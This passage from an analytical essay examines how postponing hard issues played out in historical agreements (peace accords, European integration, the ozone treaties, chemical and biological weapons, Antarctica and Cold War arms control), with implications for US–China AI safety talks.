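Joshi, Hauenstein and Quinn found that parties implemented comprehensive agreements more fully when they had signed more partial ones. Longer negotiations were generally worthwhile if they produced more partial agreements, but long negotiations that produced none were never better than short ones. Joshi attributes this to partial agreements building trust and letting the parties test measures before committing to them fully. The University of Notre Dame summary gives the direction of these relationships but not their size. The partial agreements also may not have caused the fuller implementation, since parties who already got on well might have signed more of them and also kept the final agreement.

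A more basic limit is that the study measures how well parties carried out a comprehensive accord, so its evidence on partial agreements leaves out peace processes that never reached such an accord. There may be many of these processes. The University of Notre Dame's Kroc Institute once counted more than 140 peace agreements since 1989, of which only about 37 were comprehensive, though some of the others were steps towards those 37.

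Studying only the peace processes that reach a comprehensive accord can make partial agreements look more helpful than they are. Suppose 100 processes have many partial agreements, and 20 of them reach an accord, of which 15 are carried out well. Another 100 have few partial agreements, and 40 of them reach an accord, of which 20 are carried out well. Among the accords, the success rate is 75 percent with many partial agreements and 50 percent with few. But among all the processes, 15 percent of those with many partial agreements end in a successful accord, compared with 20 percent of those with few, perhaps because the partial deals relieved the pressure for a full settlement.

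Joshi and Sánchez-Ramírez (2022), in *The Limited Impact of Partial Peace Agreements*, counted 36 partial agreements in Colombia since the 1980s and concluded that they had not been enough to end the fighting. Colombia is a hard case because the government faced several armed groups, and a deal with one did not bind the others. Joshi and Sánchez-Ramírez still think partial agreements can build trust among those who sign and encourage others to join later talks.

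The terms of a first agreement probably matter more than the number of agreements. Kane (2019), in *Peace Agreement Provisions and the Durability of Peace*, reviews Virginia Fortna's study of 48 ceasefires in wars between states. Ceasefires tended to last longer if they included measures such as monitoring, buffer zones and the withdrawal of troops. These measures make an attack harder to carry out or easier to detect, so the finding fits Kydd's argument better than the idea that any agreement creates goodwill. Kane also describes an argument for comprehensive agreements, which is that failure to carry out one reform is less likely to destroy the peace if the deal contains reforms in many areas.

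The parties to the 42 partial agreements in the 2025 study eventually negotiated over all the main issues in their conflict. Washington and Beijing have made no comparable commitment on chips, which their safety talks omit, so even a large effect in the study might not carry over to them.

### Integration in Europe

Western European governments have tested the value of starting small for more than seventy years. In 1951 six of them agreed to put their coal and steel industries under shared institutions. Jean Monnet, the French official behind the plan, hoped this would lead to cooperation in other sectors. The political scientist Ernst Haas theorized that elites and interest groups operating across national borders would drive this spread.

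*Monnet's Error?* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2015) distinguishes two ways integration could spread. People might see the benefits of a first step and want more. Or the first step might work badly by itself and force governments to add what was missing, if undoing it would be worse for them than continuing. The second way doesn't require anyone to become more trusting. Monnet's colleague George Ball recalled that the awkwardness of singling out coal and steel was useful because it would push governments to pool other production too.

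European governments took a similar gamble with the euro. Under the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, they agreed to share a currency but left banking supervision largely to national authorities and coordinated their budgets only weakly. Romano Prodi, one of the euro's founders, thought it politically impossible to propose the missing policies at the time, but he predicted that "some day there will be a crisis and new instruments will be created".

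Guiso and colleagues used Eurobarometer, a regular opinion survey, to examine whether integration had increased demand for more of it in the 15 countries that had joined the European Union by 1995. Their longest series, from 1973 to 2012, measures the share of people who called their country's membership a good thing. Support rose until 1991, when it reached more than 80 percent in southern Europe and about 60 percent elsewhere. Most of the increase came in countries that had been sceptical, as one would expect if experience of cooperation was winning people over.

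Support for membership fell after Maastricht and did not fully recover. By 2012 only 44 percent of southern Europeans thought membership was good. Each Eurobarometer survey samples different people, so Guiso and colleagues compared groups matched by age, sex, nationality, education and occupation. Between 1992 and 1993, support for membership fell most in the groups that had also turned against the single market, the single currency or political union. Goodwill from earlier cooperation evidently did not extend to these more contested steps.

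We can't tell from the data what caused the fall in support. Britain and Italy were forced out of Europe's exchange-rate system in the same year, though support did not fall especially sharply in those two countries. Guiso and colleagues suggest that official publicity may have temporarily inflated support before the treaty. The surveys polled the public, so they don't directly measure whether governments trusted each other more.

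The eurozone debt crisis, which began in 2010, is better evidence for the second way in which integration could spread. Trust in the EU among southern Europeans fell from 70 percent to 20 percent in six years, but their support for the euro stayed at around 60 percent. In Britain, Denmark and Sweden, which had kept their own currencies, support for the euro fell from 61 percent to 43 percent. One explanation from Guiso and colleagues is that people inside the eurozone expected leaving to be very costly. Governments did integrate further, introducing common supervision of banks in November 2014, which Guiso and colleagues say nobody would have anticipated before the crisis.

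*Failing Forward?* (Jones, Kelemen and Meunier, 2016) describes a recurring pattern. Governments with different interests agree only on what the least willing will accept. The gaps in the agreement later contribute to a crisis, and governments respond with another limited agreement that goes somewhat further but leaves new gaps. On this account, an incomplete agreement can eventually lead to a more complete one even if the first step made people less trusting.

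Jones and colleagues call the economic results "catastrophic" for citizens of many of the countries in crisis. Guiso and colleagues write that the recession was in many cases deeper and longer than that of the 1930s. Jones and colleagues also warned that constant crises were undermining public support for integration. In *Failing forward?* (2021), Jones, Kelemen and Meunier acknowledge that support for both the EU and the euro later recovered, but they still worry that the pattern could undermine itself in the long run.

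They also say a crisis is more likely to bring governments closer together if it affects many countries, is unfamiliar and threatens the survival of the existing arrangements. Shared institutions should already have some authority over the problem, and governments should stand to lose a lot by going back to national solutions. The US–China dialogue on AI doesn't meet the last two conditions. No joint body has authority over either country's AI developers, and either government would lose little by walking out, so a crisis might end the dialogue instead of deepening it. A crisis that exposed a gap in an AI safety agreement could also be the accident the agreement was meant to prevent.

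## Disputes that became easier, or could be left alone

The ozone treaties are probably the best-known case in which postponing a dispute turned out well. In 1985 governments signed an agreement that required no cuts in the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. They agreed on cuts in 1987 and on a full phase-out in 1990. It is hard to say how much starting small contributed to the later agreements, because the science, the chemical industry and the politics all changed in the same few years.

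### Ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable chemicals once widely used in spray cans, refrigerators and foams. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were breaking down the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Within a few years, the United States, Canada and several Nordic countries restricted CFCs in spray cans. When treaty talks began in 1982, the Nordic countries pressed for international controls, and the United States and Canada later joined them in calling for a worldwide ban on CFCs in spray cans. The European Community, whose producers had gained sales from the American restrictions, rejected the ban.

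With the talks deadlocked, governments left the cuts out of the Vienna Convention of March 1985. They promised to cooperate on research and monitoring but set no limit on any chemical. But at the last minute, the United States and its allies won a resolution calling for negotiations on binding controls, with 1987 as the target.

Industrialised countries met the target set by the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. Only 24 countries and the European Commission signed at first, and the original cuts did "not go nearly far enough", according to The Foreign Service Journal (2010). China and India stayed out. In London in June 1990, governments replaced the halving with a complete phase-out and created a fund to help developing countries pay for it.

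Two months after the Vienna signing, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, describe the hole as a political trigger, because it frightened the public in a way that a gradual decline could not have. But scientists did not establish that CFCs had caused the hole until March 1988, six months after the Montreal Protocol was signed, so firmer evidence can help explain the full phase-out but not the first cuts.

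The chemical industry had also begun to change its position. DuPont, an American company with nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs, had fought regulation since the 1970s. In September 1986 it publicly supported international limits. Its own scientists had just found that growing production would deplete the ozone layer under almost every scenario they tested. Maxwell and Briscoe think profit mattered too. The collapse of the American spray-can market had left factories with too much capacity, and real CFC prices had not risen for more than a decade. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and few companies had the skill to make them, but customers had no reason to buy them while CFCs were legal. DuPont also expected strict domestic rules if it did nothing, and a treaty would bind its European rivals as well.

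In some accounts, the Montreal Protocol was easy to agree on because substitutes for CFCs already existed. Dialogue Earth notes that DuPont identified the leading one, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. If this is the whole explanation, the ozone talks offer few lessons about setting disputes aside, since governments were only agreeing to something that had become cheap.

Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested this explanation by counting American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 candidate substitutes, and comparing them with counts for other industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Before 1987, patents and articles on the substitutes were few and their numbers were flat. Dugoua estimates that the Montreal Protocol then raised patents by about 400 percent and articles by about 500 percent. A second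 method, which used a weighted mix of chemicals as a closer comparison, gave smaller increases of about 135 and 180 percent.

Patent filings climbed gradually after Montreal. This suggests that companies had not been keeping earlier discoveries secret until the treaty created a market, since they would then have rushed to file straight afterwards. Manufacturers had abandoned most of their research around 1981, when they expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw no regulation coming. Chemists had known the molecules for decades but lacked a reason to work out how to produce them cheaply, test whether they were toxic and redesign equipment to use them.

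Dugoua's figures cannot fully separate the treaty's effect from that of the science, because the rise in patents became statistically significant only in 1989, after scientists had blamed CFCs for the ozone hole. She found a similar rise for substitutes that did not go into consumer products, so public pressure on brands was probably not the cause. But companies may have expected tougher laws because of the new science, with or without the Montreal Protocol.

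If the treaty did cause much of the research, that helps explain why a modest first step led to larger ones. Suppose governments will accept cuts that cost up to $10 a kilogram. They can eliminate half their CFCs for less than that by recycling and replacing aerosol cans with pump sprays. The other half would cost $30 a kilogram, because refrigerators and air conditioners need new chemicals, so governments would reject a complete ban. But if the first cut leads companies to develop substitutes that bring the cost down to $8, governments will accept the rest a few years later.

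Companies will only do this research if they expect the limits to last. The Montreal negotiators made that more likely by restricting trade in CFCs with countries that didn't join, and by threatening to ban imports of goods made with CFCs. A country could no longer profit by refusing to join and selling to everyone else. The Vienna Convention had no such terms, and nothing in Dugoua's figures suggests that it encouraged research, but Montreal followed so quickly that any effect of Vienna would be hard to detect.

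Negotiators also disagreed about what to limit. European governments wanted to restrict only production. According to ADST, about 40 percent of European output went abroad, so Europe could have met a cut of about that size by exporting less. Supply at home would have stayed the same, and foreign customers would have borne the whole loss. The final protocol therefore also limited consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports.

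The protocol was also unusually easy to revise. Expert panels reported regularly on the science and available technology, and members could tighten the limits on a listed chemical for everyone by a two-thirds vote, without a new round of ratification. The Foreign Service Journal calls this "review and revise" process essential to saving the ozone layer. DeSombre, a political scientist, likewise says the treaties could adapt as scientists learned more.

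Money took longer to settle. Developing countries had won an extra ten years to make their cuts, but China and India would not join without financial help. The United States resisted, fearing a precedent for a much more expensive climate fund. Under the London compromise, rich countries would pay $160 million over three years, plus another $40 million if China joined and the same if India did. Members have to renegotiate the fund every three years, which gives rich countries something to offer whenever they want further cuts. This future funding resembles the share of the easy issue that Acharya and Ortner's bargainers held back for later, although nobody seems to have planned it.

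Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) were attractive substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals because they do not harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Several governments proposed adding them to the Montreal Protocol in 2009. India and some Gulf states argued for years that HFCs belonged in the climate talks. In 2016, at a meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, governments agreed to reduce HFCs on different timetables. Rich countries began in 2019, China and most developing countries had to freeze their use in 2024, and India and several hot countries have until 2028. The protocol's existing fund helps pay for the reductions.

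The ozone hole and DuPont's change of position probably do more to explain why governments reached a first agreement in 1987 than anything in the Vienna Convention does. The stepwise design seems to have mattered more afterwards, because the limits gave companies a reason to find substitutes and gave governments an easy way to respond when companies found them. The protocol has halted 99 percent of the production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

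### Chemical and biological weapons

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of both chemical and biological weapons in war but allowed countries to keep making them. For decades diplomats discussed the two together. In 1968 Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, which few generals were relying on. Armies had used poison gas on a vast scale in the First World War and still held large stocks, so they were unlikely to give it up unless they could check that their rivals had done the same.

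The Soviet Union and many non-aligned countries objected to negotiating on biological weapons separately, because they feared governments would then lose interest in banning chemical ones. But President Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet Union accepted the separation in 1971, and governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. To reassure the countries that had objected, they included in it a promise to keep negotiating in good faith towards "early agreement" on chemical weapons.

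That agreement took almost 21 years, and the problem got worse for much of that time. Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s and killed thousands of Kurds in Halabja in 1988. The United States resumed producing chemical weapons in 1987 after an 18-year pause. The Soviet Union built up about 40,000 tonnes, the largest declared stockpile.

Two changes in the late 1980s made a treaty possible. Iraq's attacks showed that chemical weapons could spread to countries the great powers did not control. And in 1987 the Soviet Union, under Gorbachev, accepted short-notice inspections, which it had long rejected as spying. Chemical companies also helped design inspections that would protect their trade secrets. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles.

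The promise in the 1972 treaty helped keep chemical weapons on the agenda, but the long wait suggests that it did little to change anyone's mind. Leaving chemical weapons for a separate treaty may not have harmed the talks on them, since the disagreement over inspections was just as serious before 1972 and a joint treaty would have had to resolve it.

The 1972 treaty also left out a way to verify the ban on biological weapons. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union took advantage of this soon after signing by starting a secret programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

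Governments began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. The negotiations collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheaters and would expose the secrets of companies and biodefence laboratories.

Inspectors can check for chemical weapons more easily than biological ones, partly because a useful chemical arsenal weighs many tonnes. A laboratory can keep a small sample of anthrax and grow a large amount within weeks, in the same kind of equipment that makes vaccines, so there may be no stockpile to find.

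The order in which governments settled the issues also mattered. In the chemical talks, a country that wanted its rivals to destroy their weapons had to accept inspectors in return. In the biological talks, countries already had the ban, so a government that was keeping its promise, or wanted others to think so, had much less to gain from inspections and still had secrets to protect. With the easy issue settled, it had little reason to make a concession on the hard one. The Americans and Soviets might have refused inspections in 1972 no matter what they got in return, but after the treaty their critics had little left to offer.

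Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when the convention's members set up a working group to strengthen it. The group decides by consensus, and recent objections have come mainly from Iran and Russia, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). When the group met in August 2026, its Brazilian chair, Frederico Meyer, cited reports of people using AI to design new viruses as a reason to hurry.

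Meyer also set disputes aside within the talks. On the first day he took the role of consensus and the powers of the annual meeting of members off the main agenda. On the second day he did the same with economic sanctions, and asked India to consult other delegations on them separately. The separate consultations seem to have helped. By the end of the week the delegations had agreed on a paragraph about restrictions on transfers of biological materials and technology, though not on all of its details. Importing countries resent these restrictions much as China resents limits on chips.

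By the end of the session, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5 percent of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). They had accepted almost all of the text on verification. This is further from a settlement than it sounds, because the verification text mostly describes what future discussions might cover, and the United States has questioned references to anything "legally binding". The percentage also measures how much text is agreed, not how hard the rest will be to settle. Delegates have agreed to each paragraph only on the assumption that they will accept the whole report, so a failure at the end would release them from everything they had agreed.

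The group's last five working days are 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have begun to suggest moving the work to another forum, such as the Geneva Protocol. Even if the group succeeds, the members' conference in 2027 would have to act on its recommendations. Meyer has warned that if it doesn't, some decisions might wait until 2032.

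### Antarctica

By the 1940s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. A hut, a flag or a post office could serve as evidence of ownership, so each government had a reason to keep sending people. In 1952 Argentine sailors fired over the heads of a British party at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims but reserved the right to make their own.

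The 12 countries that signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 dealt with competing territorial claims by freezing them in Article IV. A country that signs does not give up its claim, or any grounds it may have for one, and does not accept anyone else's. No country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one while the treaty is in force. Australia can therefore go on regarding about 42 percent of the continent as its own, and the United States can regard the same land as nobody's, without having to settle the disagreement before their scientists work together.

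Article IV makes waiting safe, at least in law, because a government that closes a base does not weaken its claim against a rival that opens one. The treaty also prohibits military bases and weapons tests, and lets members inspect each other's stations. Japanese inspectors, for example, visited South Africa's station in 2010 (Walters, 2026, *Antarctica's 'Ice Curtain' actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released*). A claimant that left the treaty would gain little, because the other countries would still reject its claim and some might then make their own. Britain and Argentina both stayed in the treaty even while fighting over the Falkland Islands in 1982.

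Antarctica's cold climate has helped keep the dispute over territorial claims manageable at least as much as the drafting of Article IV has. Few people want to live there, and nobody has yet found a way to extract its minerals at a profit. Article IV would have come under much more pressure if the treaty had covered a temperate country with oil wells.

Governments do not entirely trust the Antarctic Treaty's freeze on territorial claims. Argentina flew a pregnant woman to its Esperanza base, where she gave birth in January 1978, and Chile has kept families at one of its stations. Under Article IV, this adds nothing to either country's claim, but both apparently thought it might help their claims if the treaty ever ended.

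Mining was a more serious threat. Scientists from rival countries can work on the same glacier without deciding who owns it, but mining requires somebody to grant licences and collect royalties. The 1959 negotiators left minerals out of the treaty. When interest in oil grew, governments spent six years negotiating a convention to regulate mining and completed it in 1988. It would have given claimant countries a special role in the committees that approved mining.

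In 1989 Australia and France refused to sign the convention, which could not take effect without all the claimants, so it never did. Public opinion had turned against mining in Antarctica, especially after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska that March. Two years later, in Madrid, governments agreed to ban all mineral activity except scientific research. The ban meant they never had to decide who could license a mine, and it was much easier to accept while no company was ready to start digging.

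The mining ban has no expiry date, though people sometimes say it ends in 2048. Until then, members can change it only unanimously. From 2048, any country with a vote in the treaty's meetings can call a conference to review it. Lifting the ban would still require binding rules on mining to be in place, and all 26 countries that had a vote in 1991 would have to ratify the change. A country can leave the Madrid agreement only if a conference approves a change that has not taken effect within three years. Its withdrawal takes effect two years after it gives notice. The United States insisted on such an exit before it would sign.

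A valuable discovery would strain the freeze on Antarctic territorial claims most, particularly if new technology made mining under the ice possible. Russia describes its seismic surveys in Antarctic waters as science, but its state geological company has also discussed the waters' potential for oil and gas. After a discovery, members would disagree about whether such surveys were research or prospecting, and they would again dispute who owned the seabed.

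Fishing already gives some idea of how this might go. A separate commission, which also works by consensus, manages the ocean around Antarctica. In 2026 it failed for the tenth year running to create a new protected area (Heath, 2026, *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*). Members also left the meeting without revising the fishing rules, despite growing pressure to catch more krill, the small crustaceans that whales and penguins eat (Heilprin, 2026, *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute*). The freeze on territorial claims has survived this dispute, but cooperation seems much harder to maintain where countries can make money now.

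### What the cases share, and how long they took

| Issue set aside | Agreement that omitted it | What happened | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts in CFCs | Vienna Convention, 1985 | Cuts agreed in 1987 | 2.5 years |
| Money for developing countries | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Fund created in 1990 | Almost 3 years |
| Chemical weapons | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Banned in 1993 | Almost 21 years |
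| Antarctic mining | Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Banned in 1991 | Almost 32 years |
| Biological verification | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Still unsettled | 54 years so far |
| Antarctic claims | Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Still frozen | 67 years so far |

In each dispute that governments settled, someone who could block an agreement came to see it differently. DuPont saw a market for substitutes, Gorbachev accepted inspectors, and Australia and France turned against mining. These changes came mostly from outside the negotiations. Regular meetings helped governments take advantage of them but were not enough by themselves. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have held review conferences since 1980 and still have no verification system.

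The parties also still had something to bargain with. Rich countries could offer money in return for further cuts in CFCs, and each superpower could offer to destroy its chemical weapons if the other did. Once the ban on biological weapons was in force, supporters of verification had no comparable offer to make.

Postponing a dispute did the least damage when nobody could use the delay to gain an advantage. Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty prevented countries from using the delay to strengthen their territorial claims. The Montreal Protocol offered partial protection by limiting CFC production while governments negotiated over the rest. No global treaty restricted the production of chemical weapons between 1972 and 1993, which left Iraq free to make the ones it used against Iranians and Kurds.

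The CFC talks moved fastest, and they were the only ones in which governments had set a target date for settling the issue they left out. The date probably helped, but governments might well have missed it if the ozone hole had appeared a few years later, or if DuPont had still been making good money from CFCs.

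## Arms control: weapons developed while limits were postponed

When governments leave a weapon out of a treaty, they usually remain free to build it. American and Soviet negotiators left weapons out several times during the Cold War, and often found them harder to limit later.

People lose the least from a ban when it comes before anyone has tested the weapon. At that stage, the armed forces give up only an option, and a few engineers lose a project. If the work goes ahead, companies win contracts, laboratories hire specialists, and officers write war plans that assume they will have the weapon. All of these people then have a reason to oppose a ban, and some of them advise the government on whether to accept one.

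Verification also tends to get harder. Radar and satellites can follow the test flights of a new missile, so each side can tell whether the other has kept a promise not to test. But neither can see from space how many warheads are inside a missile in its silo, so checking a ban at that point may require inspectors.

The two sides also rarely develop a weapon at the same speed. The country that is ahead has little reason to give up its lead. Its rival wants a ban until it catches up, and may lose interest if it then expects to get ahead. The two may therefore never want a ban at the same time, even if both would be better off without the weapon.

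### Bargaining while power is shifting

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained how a shift in power can prevent a deal that both sides would prefer to fighting. A government that is growing stronger can offer generous terms now, but it cannot commit to keeping them once it is stronger. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that this problem underlies several other explanations of war and arises from large, rapid shifts in power.

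Suppose two sides dispute a resource that yields 10 points this year and 10 next year. In either year they can divide it peacefully or fight. If they fight, the winner takes everything that is left, and each side loses two points. Side 1 has an 80 percent chance of winning this year but only a 30 percent chance next year.

If side 1 fights now, it can expect 14 points (80 percent of 20, minus 2). If it waits, side 2 will need to offer it only one point next year, because that is all side 1 could then expect from a war. Even if side 2 gives up the whole resource this year, side 1 gets only 11 points from peace, so it fights. Side 2 would be willing to promise five points next year, which would give side 1 a total of 15 and leave side 2 with five, compared with the two it can expect from a war now. But side 1 knows that side 2 would do better to break the promise when the time came.

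Side 1 would accept peace if the shift were small enough. If its chance of winning fell only to 70 percent, for example, it could expect five points next year without any promise.

Fearon and Powell wrote about war, but a postponed arms dispute can involve the same problem. If a new weapon will make one side much stronger, the other will have to negotiate later from a worse position, and nobody can reliably promise what terms it will get. It should therefore press for limits early, but its rival has a reason to stall. The bargainers in Acharya and Ortner's model could safely wait because the second issue did not change in the meantime. The argument for pressing early assumes that governments can foresee shifts in power, and American officials partly misjudged one in the 1970s.

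### The 1963 test ban

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1958, and stopped testing for nearly three years during the talks. They could not agree on how to detect violations. Fallout reveals an explosion in the open air, but an underground one can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. American officials therefore wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites, but Soviet officials expected the inspectors to be spies.

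In September 1961 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests only, which would not need inspections. The Soviet Union had just resumed testing and said it would accept only a complete ban. After the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three inspections, but the United States wanted more. By the time negotiators met in Moscow in July 1963, he had ruled out any. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, recount that he compared American assurances about spying to a cat's promise to eat the mice in a room but not the bacon. The American delegation also tried to telephone Soviet geophysicists they knew, the experts on underground tests, but none answered.

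The negotiators then set underground tests aside and within ten days agreed on a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. To win the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, Kennedy had promised aggressive underground testing and more money for the weapons laboratories. The physicist Leo Szilard warned at the time that such a programme would probably make the treaty do "just the opposite" of furthering peace, according to *Overcoming Risks and Disadvantages of Test Ban Treaty Costly but Vital*.

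The annual figures in Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017* allow a comparison of the five years before 1963 with the five years after it.

| Period | US tests | Soviet tests | Tests by all countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958–1962 | 183 | 172 | 368 |
| 1964–1968 | 229 | 75 | 337 |

American testing rose by a quarter, while Soviet testing fell by more than half. This comparison depends a good deal on the years chosen, since the earlier period includes both the pause in testing and 1962, when the nuclear powers set off a record 178 explosions. The increase is clearer over a longer period. Countries carried out about 31 tests a year up to the end of 1962 (552 in total) and about 44 a year between 1964 and 1996 (1,446 in total).

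People who see the treaty as a useful first step point out that it ended most fallout, although France and China kept testing in the open air until 1974 and 1980. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Atomic Heritage Foundation, thinks it also slowed the spread of nuclear weapons because testing underground costs much more. The US State Department says the treaty had little practical effect on weapons development but set an important precedent.

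The opposing view is that the treaty removed people's main reason for demanding a full ban. Parents had worried about radioactive fallout, and underground tests produced very little of it. In *From Activism to Apathy*, the historian Paul Boyer describes how public involvement with nuclear weapons fell to a low level between 1963 and the late 1970s. Kimball and Boese agree that the treaty's success unexpectedly reduced the pressure on governments. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, goes further, saying the treaty helped both superpowers develop new weapons by making underground tests routine.

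Both accounts seem right about the effects, so they disagree mostly about what else governments could have achieved. Governments probably could not have agreed on a complete ban in July 1963, when Khrushchev would not accept a single inspection and the Joint Chiefs were reluctant to support even a partial ban. Compared with no treaty, the partial ban was a gain because it greatly reduced fallout. The damage from the promise to the Joint Chiefs was more avoidable. Besides postponing the question of underground tests, Kennedy secured the partial ban by strengthening the institutions that would later oppose a full one.

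### Thirty-three years to a full ban

Governments began negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty only in 1994, after the Cold War had ended and most of the nuclear powers had stopped testing. Waiting had made a ban easier for them in one respect, because they could now work on their weapons using computer simulations and experiments without a nuclear chain reaction. France and China still insisted on a last series of explosions to collect data. Critics complained that the treaty would preserve whatever level of development each nuclear power had reached, according to *30 years later* (2026), an account by IPPNW, a doctors' campaign against nuclear weapons.

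India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva where every member has a veto. Australia then took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996 with only India, Bhutan and Libya voting against.

The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty still has not entered into force. All 44 listed countries with nuclear facilities must ratify it first, and nine have either not done so or withdrawn their ratification. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. But countries have mostly behaved as though it were binding. North Korea is the only one to have tested a nuclear weapon this century, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

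The old problem of inspections remains because the 1996 treaty provides for them only once it is in force. Earlier this year the United States accused China of carrying out a very small nuclear test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. Data from the treaty's monitoring stations, which already operate, do not settle the matter, and nobody has the right to send inspectors. Daryl Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association, proposes voluntary measures at former test sites until the treaty takes effect. In the association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), he recalls that campaigners suggested something similar in 2005 and that some governments dismissed it as premature.

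### SALT I and multiple warheads

The SALT I agreements of May 1972 were the first to limit the superpowers' long-range nuclear forces. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles, and a five-year interim agreement froze the number of missile launchers. Neither limited how many warheads a missile could carry. The United States had already developed multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send warheads to different targets. It first tested them in 1968 and deployed them in June 1970, on Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each. The Soviet Union did not flight-test MIRVs until 1973 and began deploying them around 1975.

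Both governments had proposed bans in 1970. The American version prohibited testing and deployment but allowed production, which suited the United States because it had already done most of its testing. The Soviet version prohibited production and deployment but allowed testing, which would have let the Soviet Union catch up. The Americans also demanded inspections on Soviet territory, limits on anti-aircraft missiles and the dismantling of early-warning radars. The arms control expert Michael Krepon argued in *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) that the Nixon administration chose terms the Kremlin could not accept. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later wrote that the offer would give the White House a "positive public posture" while Democrats in Congress were pressing for a ban.

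Verification was not the main obstacle. A ban on flight tests could have been monitored without inspectors, and a committee of senior advisers told the administration so, according to an Arms Control Wonk article (2016). Kissinger gave other reasons in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*. He said the Soviet Union was adding missiles quickly, and MIRVs were the only offensive programme Congress had funded in response. He also doubted that Soviet warheads would soon be accurate enough to threaten American missiles, and said Moscow had ignored hints about a ban. Krepon found the claim about hints disingenuous, asking why anyone would merely hint about something so important.

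The Pentagon still wanted MIRVs after the ABM Treaty had removed part of their purpose, which is one sign of entrenchment. American planners had justified MIRVs largely as a way to overwhelm Soviet missile defences with more warheads than those defences could stop, and the treaty kept the defences very small.

The freeze on launchers also made MIRVs more attractive. A government that could not build more missiles could still put more warheads on each one, and Soviet missiles were larger than American ones. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) predicted that critics would complain that the Soviet Union could catch up in MIRVs while the United States could not catch up in missiles.

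By the early 1980s the United States had 550 Minuteman III missiles carrying 1,650 warheads. The Soviet Union had about 820 land-based MIRVed missiles, which could carry more than 5,000 warheads. American submarines carried many more warheads than Soviet ones, so the Soviet Union did not lead overall. By 1990 each country had more than 10,000 long-range warheads under the counting rules of the next major treaty.

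American planners worried that the Soviet missiles could destroy American missiles in a surprise attack. The United States kept about 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos. Aiming two warheads at each silo would take 2,000 warheads, which 200 of the largest Soviet missiles could carry. The Soviet Union could in theory destroy 1,000 missiles by using 200 of its own. With single warheads, it would have needed 2,000 missiles. MIRVs therefore gave both sides a reason to fire first in a crisis, before they lost their own missiles.

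Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought more about "the implications of a MIRVed world". Krepon doubted that lack of thought was the problem, because Kissinger had sent Nixon a memo in July 1970 describing how vulnerable American missiles would become if the Soviet Union followed with its own MIRVs.

This case fits Fearon's argument fairly well. The United States had a temporary lead and the most to gain from an early ban, because a ban could have prevented the later Soviet advantage in land-based warheads. But its officials valued their lead and underestimated what would follow. The Soviet Union had strong reasons to want time for testing, so it might have rejected even a fair offer. Leaving MIRVs out of SALT I is a plausible cause of the Soviet build-up, almost all of which came afterwards, but it cannot explain the American MIRVs, which were already in service by 1972.

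Later talks had to work around weapons that already existed. In 1974 some American officials hoped to limit the Soviet Union to 360 land-based missiles with MIRVs. Kissinger wrote in Time's *The Detente Dilemma* that the Americans had then considered 1,000 Soviet MIRVed missiles intolerable, and that the Soviet Union later exceeded that number. The SALT II treaty of 1979 set the ceiling at 1,200. Since nobody could count the warheads inside a silo, the treaty treated every missile of a type that had flown with MIRVs as MIRVed.

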